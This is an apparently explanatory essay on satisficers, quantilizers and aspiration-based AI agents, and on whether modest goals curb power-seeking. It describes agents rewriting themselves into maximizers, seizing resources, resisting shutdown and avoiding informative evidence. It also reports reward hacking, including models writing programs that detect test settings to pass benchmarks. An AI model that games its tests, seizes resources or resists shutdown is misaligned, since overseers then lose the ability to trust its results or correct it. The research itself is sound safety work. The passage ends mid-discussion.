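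This is plausible for tasks that mattered over a long period of evolution, but it is hard to test. Russell acknowledges that the interpretation depends on enough assumptions. If a researcher can choose the brain's limits, its goals and its usual environment after seeing the mistake, almost any mistake can look like good design. The explanation is more convincing when the researcher sets these in advance and predicts mistakes that nobody has looked for.

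A designer can also use learning to get close to the best program. Russell and Subramanian show this for a machine like the mail sorter, which learns its networks and estimates their accuracy from examples. Suppose each network is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within 0.005 of the truth. The program built from them is within 0.02 of the best program. The guarantee assumes that future letters come from the same source as the examples.

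### When the designer doesn't know what problems to expect

A program is bounded optimal only for a particular set of environments and their probabilities. Das argues that this becomes a serious problem when an agent has to learn about the world, because its designer may not know what it will encounter.

If a designer expects only easy problems and sets the level at 0.9, but nine problems in ten turn out to be hard, the agent loses 0.16 per problem on average. A level of 0.54 would have gained 0.18, and a level of 0.7, chosen by a designer who expected equal numbers of easy and hard problems, would have gained 0.15. So it may be wise to choose a level that works reasonably well under several assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them.

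Das describes an agent, Mary, who has to make 100 yes-or-no predictions. She sees some data before each prediction, learns afterward whether she was right, and gets one unit of utility for every correct answer. In theory, she should start with a probability for every possible relationship between the data and the answers, and update these probabilities after each round. This takes far too much computation in all but the simplest cases. Mary could use any of several practical learning algorithms instead, but none is clearly best for every kind of data, even if the designer knows exactly how much computing power she has.

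Das therefore recommends a more practical standard. He proposes testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible, and using the best known program for the range of problems the agent is likely to face. He suggests imagining that you must hand over your own decisions to the program. By this standard, a satisficer is worth using if it beats the available alternatives, including those with time limits or rules based on the rate of improvement. But a better program may turn up later, so beating the known alternatives doesn't make a satisficer bounded optimal.

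Das also points out that an agent with many tasks may need a program that isn't the best for any single task. Suppose an agent has 2.5 units of time to divide between the easy problem and the hard one, and wants the highest total quality. It should spend about 1.76 units on the easy problem and 0.74 on the hard one, which gives solutions of quality 0.83 and 0.14, for a total of 0.97. If it required equal quality on both, it could reach only 0.34 on each, for a total of 0.68.

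With all 2.5 units of time, the agent could have reached a quality of 0.39 on the hard problem instead of 0.14, but it would have had no time left for the easy one. An observer who saw only the hard problem might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent gives up too easily. In these examples, time spent on one task often leaves less for the agent's other tasks, so the right aspiration level for one task depends on what else the agent has to do.

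## Does a modest target keep a capable AI agent modest?

An AI agent built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, energy and computing power. One with a target of nine paperclips needs only a little wire, so a designer might hope it would leave everything else alone.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. This is a worry because people need some of those resources. The hope is that a modest aspiration level removes the danger, but whether it does depends on which kind of satisficer the designer builds and how modest the level really is.

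### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer

Armstrong's 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, is about an agent that accepts any action bringing its expected utility up to its aspiration level. If the agent can rewrite its own program, Armstrong argues, it has an easy way to get there:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes makes a different one.
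2. A maximizer with the same abilities therefore does at least as well, unless others punish it for being a maximizer.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it can also reach the level by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
4. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very good way to ban this trick.

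The first three steps show that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the agent, but not that the agent prefers it. An agent with a level of 9 has no more reason to want 1,000 paperclips than 9. The fourth step requires a further assumption, such as a tendency to take the easiest acceptable option. For a small job, that tendency favors remaining a satisficer, because bending nine pieces of wire is easier than writing a maximizer. One reader of the post added that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so a satisficer might do better with modest demands.

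Other readers pointed out that an agent could cause the same problem without rewriting itself. It could build a separate maximizer to gather resources for it, and the maximizer might keep gathering them after the agent had met its target.

### The game show

A reader called BruceyB gave a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally has an aspiration level of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she turns those down.

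Sally knows that if she wins as a satisficer, she will take the 9, because 9 is good enough. Her expected result is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her level. So she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

The example depends on her level being almost exactly 9.

| Sally's aspiration level | Prize she takes if she wins | Expected result as a satisficer | Does she need to become a maximizer? |
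|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or less | 9 | 8.5 | No, she already meets her level |
| Above 8.5, up to 9 | 9 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Above 9, up to 10 | 10 | 9 | No, she already acts like one |

If her level is low, she doesn't need to change. If it is above 9, she turns down the first prize anyway, and no strategy can bring her expected result up to her level. She gains by changing only if her level is in between, because it is then at or just below the best expected result any strategy can achieve, and her habit of taking the first acceptable prize leaves her expected result short of it.

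Sally could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. That strategy would be to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer of this type would behave like a maximizer from the start. That is true at a level of 9, where only one strategy is good enough. At 8.5 both strategies are good enough, so she can go back to whatever tie-breaking rule she had.

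### An agent that is already at its level

Several readers asked why a satisficer would change if it already expected to reach its level. Armstrong replied that an agent content to stay as it is would never get anything done. But an agent can expect to reach its level because it expects to make nine paperclips tomorrow, and it still has to make them. The readers' objection therefore holds. An agent that already expects to reach its level has no need to become a maximizer, though its rule doesn't forbid it.

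Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the level again doesn't help. Armstrong noted that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the level, since its estimate could never fall without new information.

The argument also fails for an agent whose utility function is flat above 9. To this agent, Sally's prizes of 9 and 10 are worth the same, so its expected utility is 8.5 whichever it takes, and it gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a different utility function. He and his critic agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words.

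In 2015, Armstrong made a weaker objection that is harder to answer. He imagined an agent that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, or it could first send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Both plans reach the target, so a rule that requires only a "good enough" plan doesn't favor either one.

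How much this matters depends on the level. Imagine an agent with 10,000 possible plans, 100 of which involve seizing resources from people. Those 100 all produce at least a trillion paperclips, while most of the ordinary plans produce far fewer. If the agent picks at random among the plans that meet its level, its chance of doing harm might look like this:

| Aspiration level | Ordinary plans that meet it | Harmful plans that meet it | Chance of a harmful plan |
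|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paperclips | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Lowering the target makes harmful plans a smaller share of the agent's options by adding harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out any harmful plans. At a target of 1 trillion, the agent's only options are the plans a maximizer would consider, so calling it a satisficer makes no practical difference.

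### Checking the count forever

An agent whose utility function is flat above its target can still gain expected utility by becoming more certain that it has reached the target. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an agent built to make a million paperclips and stop. As the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the agent has only imperfect evidence that it has succeeded, so it never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. It goes on making paperclips to reduce that probability, and might build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have gone wrong.

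Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has made a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After its first count, it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fell short. If each recount cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, the first recount raises its expected utility by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009 and the one after that by 0.000009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and an agent with no other goal will pursue any gain, however small.

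A small target doesn't keep a capable agent modest. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips but would always rather become more certain that it has them than do nothing. Penalizing extra paperclips doesn't help either. When a reader of Armstrong's post suggested this, Armstrong replied that an agent that wanted exactly nine would take over the universe to check its count and to avoid making a tenth by accident.

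The agent keeps checking because checking doesn't reduce its utility. If each recount reduced its utility by 0.00002, it would stop after two, just as a searcher who pays for every offer stops once the expected gain no longer covers the cost. The difficulty is penalising the agent for everything it might use up or damage, including things its designer didn't think of. The reading-group guide suggests that short time horizons and goals that need few resources would also make large investments less attractive.

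An agent with other values would take some of these drawbacks into account without an added penalty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To argue that an agent would do something dangerous because it is useful, one also has to show that the agent cares little enough about everything else to do it. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused. This is some evidence that a model can recognize what a crude goal leaves out, but a model's answer in a conversation is a poor test of what an agent would do with real power.

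Bostrom also considers an agent that is content once it is 95% sure of success. This is an improvement because the agent can stop checking. But it is still a satisficer in Armstrong's sense, with an aspiration level of 0.95 for its expected utility, so the earlier problem remains. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees it will reach 95% in a way people would find natural.

The target level matters because it determines how much the agent can still increase its chance of success. If ordinary methods give it a 99.9% chance of success, more resources can add at most 0.001 to its expected utility, and even a small downside outweighs that. If ordinary methods succeed only 40% of the time, the agent can gain up to 0.6 by acquiring more resources or preventing people from switching it off. An agent that gets partial credit up to a trillion paperclips behaves like any other paperclip maximizer until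 it has made a trillion.

### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep running and keep its options open. Their theorem applied to agents that always choose the best action. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended it to many other decision rules, including satisficing.

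In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can end up with an apple, a cherry, or a ghost that kills him. Avoiding the ghost leaves two possible outcomes, and meeting it leaves one. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A satisficer in their sense picks at random among the outcomes that meet its aspiration level.

| Aspiration level | Assignments that favor fruit | Ties | Assignments that favor the ghost | Average chance of fruit |
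|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 is a maximizer, because only the best outcome is good enough, while one with a level of 0 accepts any outcome. The average chance of staying alive is the same at every level, because the agent survives in two of the three outcomes (the fruit) and each outcome is equally likely to have any of the three utilities. On this argument, lowering the aspiration level doesn't make the agent less inclined to keep its options open.

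The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that A turns into when the labels of some outcomes are swapped, and the swaps must leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. Any utility function has many versions, made by shuffling its values among the outcomes. Among all these versions, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A.

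This holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, even a rule that always picks the worst option. The tendency therefore doesn't come from seeking high utility.

This tendency requires the agent to choose among final outcomes and be able to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their other main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room, so changing the agent's rewards couldn't send it to the others. A better explorer can reach many more outcomes, most of them outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to grow as AI agents become more capable, though they call this speculation. They also say their results don't prove that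 anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world.

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He criticizes the 2021 theorem, but the later one relies on the same kind of counting. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents would tend to go there. Similarly, giving the ghost in Pac-Man ten different ways to end the game would reduce the average chance of fruit from 2/3 to 2/12. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second conclusion.

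He also objects that an agent acts on the utility function it has, not on shuffled versions of it. A designer who asks for nine paperclips isn't drawing a goal at random from all possible goals. The count would be informative if mistakes in design or training were about equally likely to produce any of the versions, but nobody has shown that they are. Keeping options open is also much less extreme than seizing control. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

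### Choosing among acceptable plans

Turner claimed that no rule based on expected utility could avoid the tendency. Jobst Heitzig, who designs aspiration-based agents, replied that he saw no formal proof of this and that the argument seemed to assume the agent picks at random among acceptable plans. His own agents are meant to use safety criteria to choose among them.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers more than satisficers that pick at random. It applies equally to a satisficer that takes the acceptable option with the lowest expected utility. But it covers only decision rules that depend solely on expected utility. An agent that also considers how much power each plan would give it falls outside the theorem, so Heitzig is right about the agents he has in mind.

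His reply also makes the height of the level relevant again. Suppose the ghost in the Pac-Man example stands for a harmless shutdown, and the agent shuts down whenever that is good enough. With a level of 0, it shuts down under all six assignments of utility. With a level of 3, it does so under four, and with a level of 7 under only two, the same as a maximizer. A low level gives a cautious tie-breaking rule more plans to choose from, although it doesn't make the agent cautious by itself. When only the best plan meets the level, the rule has no effect.

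Heitzig doesn't claim that an aspiration level is enough for safety. He rejects choosing at random among acceptable plans, partly because harmful plans may not be rare among them. A critic told him that an agent with a target of just a few trillion paperclips might still fight people who could shut it down. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem, and said the agent should refuse a task of that size because the task would probably interfere with what other people want.

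### An upper limit as well as a lower one

An ordinary satisficer only requires a plan to meet a minimum expected utility, so if it can accept any plan, it can also accept the most extreme one. In 2017, Armstrong proposed fixing this with a "doubly bounded satisficer", which aims for an expected utility between a lower limit q and an upper limit r. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because that could push its expected utility above r.

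One of Armstrong's examples shows how an agent's behavior depends on the range within which it must keep its expected result. The agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it chooses, and the range is very narrow.

| Middle of the range | A policy that works |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | Always take the lower number |
| 1/2 | Choose at random |
| 0.6 | Take the higher number 60% of the time, and otherwise choose at random |
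| 2/3 | Always take the higher number |

The highest possible average is 2/3, so an agent with a range around that value has to act like a maximizer. With a lower range it can't maximize all the time, but at 0.6 it can still maximize more than half the time.

*Agents that don't become maximisers*, a companion post from the same year, concedes this weakness. The agent may mix an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the target range is 0.8 to 0.95, the agent could pursue the extreme plan with 90% probability and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong admitted in the comments that in this respect the design "isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer.

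A modest target removes the need for endless checking. A reader asked what would stop the agent from gathering resources to make itself ever surer of staying in its range. The answer was that the agent could do this but wouldn't have to, because a little doubt about its sensors might lower its expected utility from 0.90 to 0.89, which is still in the range.

The design can also favor inconsistent preferences. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, one of them will be removed at random, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. It can succeed with circular preferences, choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. Choosing at random would also work, but every policy that follows a consistent ranking fails because it averages less than 4 or more than 6.

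The agent may also prefer not to learn certain things. If its estimate is already in the target range, watching a videotape that settles the question would push the estimate out of that range. The agent therefore has a reason not to watch the tape, which is a problem when people rely on it for accurate information.

A low upper limit on expected utility provides a guarantee that an ordinary satisficer lacks. If utility can't fall below 0 and the limit is 0.1, the agent can't choose a plan with more than a 10% chance of a result worth 1. But limiting utility may not limit harm. For example, the agent could seize every factory in the world and run each at a tenth of its capacity.

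## How well do AI agents built to hit a target perform?

An aspiration-based agent is an AI agent designed to bring an expected result to a given value or range without maximizing it. If it knows exactly how its environment works, it can hit any achievable target. Hitting a target is harder for an agent that has to learn from experience. Language models given a target only as an instruction sometimes overshoot it by thousands of units.

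Designers want such agents because the reward an agent pursues is usually a stand-in for what people want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases where pursuing the reward defeated its purpose. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, so it never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed achieved it by growing large legs and falling over.

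Newer and far more capable models do similar things. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write fast programs for graphics chips, in a loop that kept improving on the best version so far. Although nobody told the models to cheat, winning programs repeatedly checked whether they were running under the test's settings, and were fast under those settings but slow or even wrong under others. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) didn't carry over to new settings, though Gallego counts only some of these as gaming.

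A target can relieve this pressure if an honest program is fast enough to meet it. But a cheating program meets the target too, so the designer also has to decide how the agent chooses among acceptable actions.

### Hitting a target in a known environment

Heitzig, who argued that agents should use safety criteria to make this choice, helped start SatisfIA, a research project to design such agents. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm from the project. The agent has a complete model of its environment, including what it can do in each situation and how likely each result is. It can never return to a situation it has left, so every task ends.

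The user gives the agent a target range for the expected total of some quantity. The agent then does the following:

1. It works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each situation, and after each action.
2. It picks an action it likes for other reasons, such as safety. If that action would take it too high or too low, it sometimes takes another action that pulls the other way.
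3. It sees what happens, sets a new target that it can still reach, and repeats the second step.

The first step involves calculating how to maximize the quantity, but only to find out what is possible. A target between the lowest and highest possible totals can always be met.

The second step is easiest to see with a single number as the target. If one action is worth L on average and a better one is worth H, the agent should take the better one with probability

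p = (target − L) / (H − L).

An agent choosing between actions worth 4 and 10 must pick each with equal probability to hit a target of 7, because (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/2. To hit a target of 5, it must pick the better action one time in six. It hits these targets only on average, since any single choice gives it 4 or 10.

The third step is less obvious, because simply subtracting what the agent has already received from its target can fail when luck plays a part. Suppose an apple-picking robot has a target of 10 apples. Half the time, it gets 15 apples from the first tree and its day ends. Otherwise, it gets 1 apple and can then pick anywhere from 0 to 9 more. If it subtracts, it picks 9 more on the unlucky days to reach 10. Its average is then (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, because it did nothing to offset the days when it got 15.

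The algorithm takes the lucky days into account. Before the first tree, the robot can expect between 8 and 12.5 apples, depending on what it does later. Its target of 10 is four-ninths of the way up this range, so on an unlucky day it sets its new target to 4, which is four-ninths of the way from 0 to 9. It then finishes with 5 apples on unlucky days and 15 on lucky ones, for an average of 10.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total will be in the target range if the range is realizable and the model is correct. The guarantee doesn't limit how far a single result may be from the target. It also doesn't stop the agent from mixing an extreme action with a very unproductive one, which was a weakness of Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer.

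### Using the remaining freedom for safety

A target range leaves the agent more freedom than a single number. Suppose the range is 8 to 12. The action that looks safest can lead to an expected total anywhere from 10 to 20, depending on what the agent does afterward, and another action can lead to anywhere from 0 to 9, so the agent can take either one and still keep its expected total within the range.

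If the agent keeps its range four units wide, its new range is 10 to 14 after the safe action and 5 to 9 after the other. To stay between 8 and 12 overall, it has to take the safe action exactly 60% of the time. If it narrows its range to two units, its new range after the safe action is 10 to 12, which is within the original range, so it can take the safe action every time. However, the narrower range leaves it less freedom later.

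Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for judging which actions are safe:

- **Low variance.** The agent prefers actions that keep its actual total close to the expected one.
- **Familiar behavior.** The agent stays close to a default way of acting, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks.
- **Low disordering potential.** The agent avoids situations in which it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or wanted to do so.

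They measure disordering potential with entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If every action has only one possible result, the entropy equals the logarithm of the number of different action sequences still open to the agent. The criterion therefore works against the tendency to keep options open that Turner and Tadepalli described. But entropy doesn't measure harm. Rolling a die has an entropy of log 6, while a switch with two positions adds at most log 2, even if it controls a power station.

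Maximizing safety scores could backfire just as maximizing a reward can, because these scores are stand-ins too. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend making safer actions more likely without always taking the safest. The agent adds up each action's penalties, g, and chooses the action with probability proportional to exp(−βg). With β = 1, an agent choosing between actions with total penalties of 1 and 3 takes the first 88% of the time. With β = 0, it is equally likely to take either. The safety criteria are heuristics, and the proof that the agent hits its target doesn't show that these criteria make the agent safe.

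The algorithm can also handle several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and euros, without combining them into a single score. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture, for at most €1 each. With two quantities, the agent finds three policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation) whose expected results form a triangle that contains an acceptable point. It then mixes its actions to stay within reach of the target. Each extra quantity requires one more policy. In tests on random environments, the number of attempts needed to find these policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, though Dima and colleagues couldn't prove that it always does.

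If a user gives only a lower limit, the agent starts out as a satisficer. As it narrows its range over time, it may acquire an upper limit, and then it has to avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

### Learning to hit a target

Few agents have a complete model of their environment. During a two-month internship with Heitzig in 2023, before the SatisfIA algorithm existed, Clément Dumas tested whether agents could learn to hit targets. Dumas adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience to estimate the total reward each action will lead to. A standard Q-learning agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

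The first version of the agent used a fixed setting λ between 0 and 1. At every step, it aimed for the value a fraction λ of the way from its lowest estimate to its highest, so λ = 0 minimized reward and λ = 1 maximized it. In a bandit problem, the agent's average reward rose in a straight line with λ, as expected. But in a grid-based boat race, the relationship looked more like a quadratic curve.

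The relationship between λ and average reward can be curved whenever earlier choices affect later ones. Suppose an agent earns 20 only if it makes the better choice twice in a row, and nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.5, it makes the better choice half the time, so it succeeds a quarter of the time and earns 5 on average, not 10. In general, it earns 20λ² on average. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the curve can't tell which λ will produce a given average reward.

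Dumas therefore gave the agent a target for its total reward and had it update the target after each step. One version subtracted the agent's latest reward from the target. Another rescaled the target to fit what was still possible, much as the apple-picking robot does. All the tests used neural networks to estimate rewards, and Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy earned 1.

In the bandit problem, the agents' average reward eventually came close to the target. Early in training, their estimates were too low, so they took the most rewarding actions and overshot. Later, they learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of each run. Plain subtraction was more stable than rescaling, although rescaling is better in theory.

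Rescaling needs accurate estimates, while a maximizer only needs to rank the actions correctly. Suppose two actions are really worth 4 and 10, but the agent estimates 2 and 5. A maximizer still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 5 takes that action every time, because by its estimates only that action reaches the target. It gets 10 each time, when taking the action one time in six would have averaged 5. An agent that subtracts rewards may detect that it has exceeded its target and aim lower.

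Dumas then trained two sets of estimates separately and used them as lower and upper limits. After 100,000 training steps, the underlying agents had settled on how to behave in the bandit problem and the boat race, but their estimates were still too low. Only after a million steps did rescaling do as well as subtraction in both. In a third environment, an empty grid with an exit to find, the method still did poorly. Dumas suspected, but didn't test, that the two sets of estimates came from different parts of the grid, because one agent mostly stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit.

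These were small experiments by a newcomer to the field, and standard Q-learning was also unstable on the empty grid, so the results don't show that learning to hit a target is impossible. Heitzig and colleagues switched to planning with a known model partly because of these problems. The 2024 paper reports encouraging early results from learning with a single quantity.

### Quantilizers

An agent can also avoid extremes by staying close to what people normally do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 1% when q = 0.01.

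MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes this as a way of making satisficing precise. The aspiration level is the score that separates the top fraction of actions from the rest. Because the designer sets the fraction rather than the score, some action always meets that level. The trusted distribution also determines which acceptable action the agent takes. It offers some protection against a satisficer turning itself into a maximizer, since a person would rarely take such an action.

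Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can be expected to do. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its cost, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Costs can't be negative. The derivation has two steps:

1. The top fraction q has a total probability of q. To choose only from this group, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and reduces all others to zero. (If an action straddles the boundary, its probability rises by less.) No action's probability can therefore exceed γ(a)/q.
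2. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. This is at most Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a), which equals 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, the agent's expected damage is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one action does 1,000 units of hidden damage, all others do none, and a person would take the harmful action once in a million choices. The person's expected damage is then 0.001 units per choice, and the agent's is at most 0.1.

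| Agent | Highest possible chance of the harmful action | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000 |

Taylor also proved that among all agents that keep each action's probability within 1/q times its trusted probability, none gets a higher expected utility.

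The guarantee is useful only if harmful plans are much rarer than q in the trusted distribution. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the 100 plans that involved seizing resources produced the most paperclips. If the trusted distribution makes every plan equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only from those 100. It will then seize resources every time, which is consistent with the guarantee because 100 times 1% is 100%.

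MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions five times in a row, it can make a given sequence of actions up to 100,000 times more likely than it would be without this selection. Choosing a complete five-step plan from the top 10% of plans keeps the limit at 10 times, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length.

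### Quantilizers against imitation

A designer could skip the ranking and have the agent copy human demonstrators, which is the same as setting q = 1. Carey compared the two approaches by splitting an agent's true performance into explicit reward and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and the demonstrators lose at most k to it on average, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

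The result changes if some actions have hidden benefits. Factory workers, for example, may spend time on safety checks that don't increase output. An agent that copies only the most productive shifts could drop the checks that kept the workers' average harm so low. If hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximizing, not from a quantilizer in between.

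Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of people playing them and a reward that an agent could exploit.

| Game | Recordings | Reward | How the maximizer exploited it | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
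| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave them a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, because with q = 0.1 the pinball agent had only 38 games to learn from. The agents also learned only an approximation of how the best players behaved, which the theory doesn't allow for.

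### How ambitious should a quantilizer be?

A smaller q makes a quantilizer more ambitious. *When to use quantilization* points out that the best q depends on how much the explicit reward improves toward the top of the ranking and how much hidden loss there is. If the reward hardly improves, the agent should imitate people. If there is no hidden loss, it can take the best action that people take.

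To see how these two factors interact, suppose the demonstrators' rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed performance is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

This is the formula from the search through uniform offers, where q is the share of offers accepted and k is the cost of seeing one, so the best q is √(2k). If k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.80. Imitation guarantees 0.48, and q = 0.01 guarantees only about −1.0.

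Unlike the effort of searching, k measures what the designer forgot to include, so the designer is unlikely to know it. Armstrong raised this problem in 2020 in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*. He argued that there is no principled way to set q, because the designer may not know whether the real world requires a high q or a low one.

Suppose k could be either 0.02 or 0.0002, for which the best values of q are 0.2 and 0.02 respectively. If the hidden loss is small, choosing q = 0.2 lowers the guarantee from 0.98 to 0.90. If it is large, choosing q = 0.02 lowers the guarantee from 0.80 to −0.01. In this example, it is much better to err towards the larger, more cautious q.

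That doesn't fully answer Armstrong, because it isn't always clear which choice is cautious. He asks what a conservative agent should do if it finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

### Language models with thresholds

Designers can also apply aspiration levels to language models while the models generate text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes one quality of a response, such as helpfulness, and only requires others, such as harmlessness, to meet a threshold. Engineers take the same approach with classifiers.

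Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), SITAlign takes ten likely tokens and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished response would be with each one. It then makes the tokens with better estimates more likely. Harmlessness affects the choice only if the response would otherwise fall short of the harmlessness threshold. The method doesn't retrain the model, so users can have different thresholds.

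To check that a threshold was sensible, the researchers scored responses from a small model, Zephyr-7B, for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of all the qualities, using GPT-4 to judge each method's responses against a baseline model's. They set the thresholds so that SITAlign would win or tie half the time on the secondary quality.

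| Quality to maximize | Quality with a threshold | Result for SITAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Rate of wins and ties for helpfulness 22.3% higher than the rival's |
| Helpfulness | Humor | About 10% higher |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source | Higher |

The rival method did better on the secondary qualities, as one would expect, since it kept trying to improve them. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold made responses less helpful and only slightly more harmless, and the gains in harmlessness eventually levelled off. So for these models, a moderate threshold made responses much more helpful and only a little less harmless than a higher one did, at least by GPT-4's ratings.

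But the threshold applies to an average. If two equally likely continuations would score −2 and −20, their average of −11 meets a threshold of −12, although one of them falls well short. The agent that averaged its paperclips before comparing them with its aspiration level had the same problem. SITAlign also maximizes helpfulness without an upper limit, so it could still exploit errors in how helpfulness is scored. The researchers leave open whether thresholds can prevent this.

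### Language models that overshoot

Telling a language model about a target is simpler than building one into how it chooses words, but the results can be much worse. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with tasks modeled on how a body keeps its temperature stable, where too much is as bad as too little. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did every task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

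In one task, two models each had to keep a single quantity near a target while the quantity drifted at random. At each step, the model saw the current value and a score that went down if the quantity overshot the target, then decided how much to add. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had to keep two independent quantities on target, both often did well at first and then began adding far too much of one.

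In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second quantity 287 units above its target by step 28. From step 31, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount it added by 5, with only a few interruptions. By step 100, the second quantity was 10,978 units above its target, while the first was only 3 above. In another run, the same model kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding 3 or 4 units of one and finished 227 above its target.

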